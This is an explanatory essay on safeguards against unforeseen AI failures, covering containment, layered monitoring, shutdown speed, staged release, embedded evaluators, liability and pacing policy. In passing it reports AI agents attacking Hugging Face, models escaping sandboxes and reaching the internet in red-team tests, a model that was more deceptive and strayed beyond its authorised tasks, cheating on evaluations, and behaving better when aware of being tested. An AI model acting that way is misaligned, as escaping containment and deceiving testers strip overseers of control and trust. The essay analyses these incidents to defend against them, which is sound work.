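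Resilience can limit the harm from unforeseen failures because it doesn't depend on predicting their cause. A backup, for example, can restore a file no matter what deleted it, and Hugging Face stopped the July attack by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. If the change comes much faster, or if society cannot survive the first serious failure, resilience will not be enough. Their argument is therefore strongest for failures whose harm is local or recoverable, for which Taleb and colleagues also accept ordinary risk management.

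Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised the opposite worry in 2025, that people will use a lack of evidence as an excuse not to regulate AI. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring proof of harm before regulating rewards companies that do not look for harm.

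Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may build from rules that make them assess, document and report risks. They think the reporting and assessment rules should not have to meet a high standard of evidence, because their purpose is to produce evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall makes a similar point about precaution in general, that the more a remedy is likely to teach people about a threat, the less evidence they should need before using it.

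Reporting rules still take some time and money, and companies might produce long documents from which regulators learn little. But a regulator who does not know which failures to expect can defend these rules more easily than a ban. Society can still use a model that turns out to be harmless, and if a model has a hidden flaw, the records may help someone recognise the problem while it is still small.

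## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the failure

Some AI safeguards can work against a failure that no one has identified, just as a locked laboratory door keeps a dangerous microbe inside whether or not anyone knows what makes it dangerous. These safeguards are most useful against unforeseen failures when their designers needed to know very little in advance.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer, but nobody could estimate the risk. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to restart them.

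They sorted experiments by estimated risk and set stricter containment for each higher level. The lowest level required little more than good laboratory habits, while the highest required airlocks and treated exhaust air. For riskier work, researchers would also have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous germs, would stay off-limits.

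The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976. The rules slowed research, partly because a team in Alabama needed more than a year to breed a weak enough bacterium. To test the original fear, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The agency began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

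Asilomar is a good precedent for acting without knowing the risks, because its barriers worked whatever the danger was and its rules changed as people learned more. But scientists chose the level of containment by guessing the risk, so an experiment whose risk they badly underestimated would have had too little protection. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Some AI agents have also looked for ways out of their containment, which bacteria do not do.

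### Acting before anyone has confirmed the danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The company intended these protections for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In one trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon, participants using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not confirm that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

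In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for products that could help a novice cause severe biological harm to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could do so. By December it was planning as though new models in general could pose a "high" risk, according to *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg Government brief (Coulton, 2025).

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and applied its strictest security before confirming this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reported that further tests had confirmed the level. If the company had waited for confirmation, Astra would have had weaker protection for most of August.

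In all three cases, the company had already listed the danger and was unsure only about its size. Only some protections also help against unlisted failures. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 blocked help with particular weapons and would not, for example, stop a bad shortcut from spreading through shared code. But ASL-3 also limited how fast data could leave the computers that store the model. Because the model's files are very large, this limit slows theft by a spy, an employee or the model itself, whatever weakness they use to get in.

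### Margins and layers

Engineers often deal with the unknown by building things stronger than their calculations require. John Roebling planned the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be about six times as strong as necessary. In 1878, builders discovered that a supplier had been passing off bad wire as good. Much of it was already in the cables, but Roebling's margin kept the bridge several times stronger than it had to be, without his having to foresee the fraud. Workers added extra wires to make up some of the loss.

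Anthropic included a similar margin in its first scaling policy, in 2023. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to set its warning levels low enough to leave room for a sixfold increase. With such a margin, a company will sometimes restrict a model that was safe. A more serious problem is that nobody has a unit for how misaligned a model is, as bridge builders have tonnes for load. More computing power may also produce a new kind of behaviour, which a margin set for the old kind would not cover.

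Layered safeguards rely on one measure catching what another misses. When the core at Three Mile Island partly melted, a thick concrete building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The building's designers did not have to predict the operators' mistake.

Safeguards, like programs that vote on an answer, help much less if they tend to fail together. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures and their misses are unrelated, one failure in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of failures get past all three for a shared reason, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, and small improvements to each safeguard hardly reduce that number.

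OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes layers of monitoring, alignment training and security. In the monitoring layer, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass suspicious cases to slower AI investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. These categories are broad enough to catch many failures that nobody has described in detail, but helpful notes that mislead other companies' agents would fit none of them. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so its layers may share blind spots.

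### Containment and the off switch

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that the company then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This was a good use of red-teaming because the testers only had to specify the boundary and did not have to predict how a model might cross it.

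OpenAI reports that containment has brought great cost and delay to its research, and in August many Astra experiments were still waiting to move to secure systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The institute resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter limits and live monitoring, which made the tests safer but less like the attacks they imitate.

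Every connection an agent needs for its work is also a possible way out. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the agents in the July attack got out through the only outside route OpenAI had allowed them. In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent used an ordinary network service to reach an outside chatbot.

Some failures can happen without a network connection. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers, so a company could itself carry a flaw out of the sealed system by training another model on the first model's harmless-looking output. Any containment used during training also ends when the company gives customers access to the model.

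If containment fails, staff can still try to stop the model. OpenAI has built a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its systems halt work automatically if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The sooner a faulty system is stopped, the less damage it can do. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. At that average rate, stopping it after 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $6 million. But someone first has to notice the problem and decide to act. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to investigate. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, a 35-second shutdown would account for about 1% of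 the total time.

OpenAI's new rule for those second 30 minutes may matter more than the 35 seconds. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that an alert is false. Under this rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue after the June alert would have been expected to pause it once they recognized that they did not understand what the agents were doing.

False alarms interrupt legitimate work, and staff who receive too many may start dismissing them quickly. A shutdown cannot undo slow harm that nobody has noticed, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions for weeks, or recall a model whose parameters are already public. Once a hospital depends on an AI system, switching it off may itself put patients at risk.

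### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A company that first releases a model to a few people can discover unforeseen failures while they are still small. OpenAI did this internally with a model that could work on a goal for a long time. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around its isolation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these failures when it designed its safeguards. According to IT Brief, it halted access, turned the incidents into new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored access for a limited group.

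Larger and longer release stages can reveal more failures. If a failure affects one user in 10,000 each week, a four-week trial with 1,000 users has about a one in three chance of including even one case. With 100,000 users, it would probably include about 40, although someone would still have to recognise them. Small stages also miss failures that appear only when agents from many companies interact, and harms that users enjoy, as OpenAI learned from its flattering GPT-4o update. Releasing in stages loses the developer time and sales, and customers outside the first group go without the product.

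Sometimes a company stops before the next stage, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

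These were familiar failures, and OpenAI had tests for them. The decision may still have protected people against unfamiliar ones, since a model that deceives its testers in known ways is more likely to have other faults. But better results from the next model would be weaker evidence that those other faults were gone, because developers can fix the behaviour a test measures without fixing its cause.

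In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company's safeguards change between training and release. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated systems. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. It acknowledges that the stricter requirements slow its releases. This order makes sense for unforeseen failures because the strongest barriers come first, when the company knows least about the model. Once customers have the model, safety depends much more on recognising bad behaviour.

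### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a finished model for a few weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

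Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would be able to tell |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that tests and monitors may have missed |
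| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

METR's task is the most relevant to unlisted failures because, within one training run, METR can choose its own priorities and change its search as it learns. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that has four months, much longer than most outside tests, but starts from four set questions about one kind of failure.

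The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part in the six-week project and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but sees the terms as a retreat from the pledge.

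Evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings under such terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and METR still reported that it had detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. But outsiders cannot tell what a company persuaded an evaluator to leave out, so the right to disclose the restrictions matters. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

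Evaluators working inside a developer still face the limits of testing. When Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also talked more about being tested, so Apollo had less confidence in the improvement. Bank supervision shows that finding a problem is also not enough. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved safety warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators who can report problems but not stop anything may also see their warnings go unresolved.

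### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for failures that no regulator has listed. US law has applied this idea to nuclear power since 1957. Each reactor's operator must now carry about $500 million in insurance, and if damages exceed that amount, all operators contribute to a shared fund of more than $15 billion. In the most serious accidents, victims do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island without needing to have predicted the stuck valve.

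The incentive created by liability weakens when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $10 million because it can lose only what it has. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the danger justifies.

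The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that came close to being much worse, and that developers be required to buy insurance before any harm occurs. He argues that insurers would judge safety better than auditors chosen by the developer, because insurers would lose their own money if they were wrong.

Insurers tend to exclude risks they cannot price. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism until the US government agreed to share the losses. In January 2026, standard wording for excluding generative AI from business liability policies became available in the United States. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests that the government make insurers price imaginary AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. The exercise would give insurers practice in estimating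 losses, but only from disasters that somebody had imagined.

The type of liability matters as much as the amount. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with safety laws. Under that standard, a developer could avoid paying for a failure that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Strict liability would cover such a failure because it does not require proof of carelessness. Developers object that strict liability could make them pay for accidents they had no way to prevent. It would probably also make some useful products more expensive or keep them off the market.

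### Slowing down

All these measures work better if people have time between models to find out what went wrong. That is the main argument for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common standards and limits on speed among democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

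Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thinks this made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the terms of the worked example on waiting, a delay had almost no chance of exposing a flaw in 2023 and has a much higher chance now.

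This is right about swarms of agents, which nobody could have studied in 2023, but it is too strong as a general claim. Researchers later produced emergent misalignment in a model with only half a billion parameters, so a suitable experiment was already possible in 2023. Governments could also have used six months to prepare laws and incident reporting, which do not require a dangerous model to study.

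In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to secure the model and improve its alignment.

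The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long a waiting period needs to be. OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing 22 days after the June alert. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents, and at least six months to find one from January. A 14-day wait would have ended before any of these discoveries, and a 90-day wait would have covered only OpenAI's and perhaps the first of Anthropic's. The companies now monitor their models more closely, so they may notice the next failure sooner, but the wait would still need to be longer than the time they take to notice it.

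Slower growth would not help with a failure that appears only above some level of ability, because earlier models would give no warning of it. It would also help little if companies spent the extra time improving their scores on existing tests.

### Who must prove what

The proposals for AI rules in late 2026 differ most in what happens when nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, lets the companies decide. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have put the burden of proof on the government. Amodei's November outline and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a December policy paper, would move much of that burden to the developer.

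| Proposal | Who has to do or show what | When work can continue |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | At the company's discretion |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Unless the court blocks the model |
| Amodei's outline | Companies assess risks when they start training or internal use; government or licensed testers check models | Unless testers block release or internal training |
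| Microsoft's proposal | Developers must submit the most advanced models to government testing before release | After testing, within any limits the government sets |

Auditors who check whether a company's controls work may help with failures that nobody listed, because a working shutdown procedure is useful whatever goes wrong. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the six companies in the accord as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

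The test in Anthropic's draft bill would be almost useless against an unforeseen failure, because a government lawyer cannot show a judge that a danger is imminent if nobody has thought of it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. By contrast, Amodei himself had called for mandatory testing in June, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). By November he wanted testers to be able to block a model even during internal training, according to the commentator Michael Parekh's summary of the outline.

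Microsoft argues that governments should test the most advanced models themselves because such models may have new abilities and poorly understood risks. This justifies testing before release, but testers can still pass a model whose flaw they did not think to test for. The paper's other proposals depend less on foresight. Microsoft wants controls outside the model to limit what each agent may do, and an externally controlled "safety brake" for the most consequential systems. It also wants legislators to empower governments in advance to restrict AI activities that turn out to be too dangerous, for instance by limiting access to computing power. A government could then respond to an unforeseen danger without waiting for a new law.

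Amodei's fifth principle would go furthest, because it would block a more capable model unless its safety had improved to match. But someone would have to measure that improvement. Without a reliable measure, the rule becomes either a ban or a matter of opinion, which is also Westover's objection to pacing by safety case.

### Objections to pacing

Many people worry that a slower United States would lose its lead to China. Amodei shares the concern and wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed American progress by the full 90 days and China did not slow down. In practice, the waits would use up less of the lead, because companies could use older models for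 research in the meantime. The policy writer Felix Choussat argues that the two countries could agree to slow down together and let auditors inspect each other's leading AI companies. Such inspections need no new technology, but each government would have to let its rival's inspectors see some of its most valuable secrets.

A single company that slows down may also change very little. If the leader delays by six weeks and its closest rival is four weeks behind, the next level of capability arrives only four weeks later, from a different company. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses can let one careless company lower the standards of the others. Delay still reduces the risk from the careful company's own models, and it can encourage others to follow, as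 happened with evaluators. But an agreement among companies to slow down could break competition law, so Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a six-week delay in AI postponed an effective cure by six weeks, about 70,000 more people would die. That would be a serious harm, but a short delay to one model would rarely hold up a treatment by the same amount, because trials and manufacturing take years. The objection is stronger against a long pause on all advanced AI than against a short wait before a model helps to build its successor.

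Some suspect that the companies are acting in their own interest, since rich companies can more easily afford rules on testing and audits, and talk of danger can make a product sound powerful. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, but one day's price is poor evidence of a motive. A fairer test is whether a company supports rules that would bind it when compliance is expensive. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a close race, and Anthropic's draft bill is evidence against the suspicion of self-interest.

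The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks pacing is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 does not help much if nobody knows where the edge is. After the November essay, he revised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, waiting 14 days after each would delay that loss by 84 days.

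In the calculation, the extra days only postpone disaster, whereas Amodei expects people to use them to prevent it. But Häggström's main point still holds, because 84 days is very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. He believes a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do, a position its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended this position against the writer Scott Alexander.

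Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. That promise lets development continue as long as the company's leaders are optimistic, and a failure they don't foresee gives them no reason to change their minds before it happens. OpenAI has said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which could at least keep that decision from being made by the people with most to gain from continuing.
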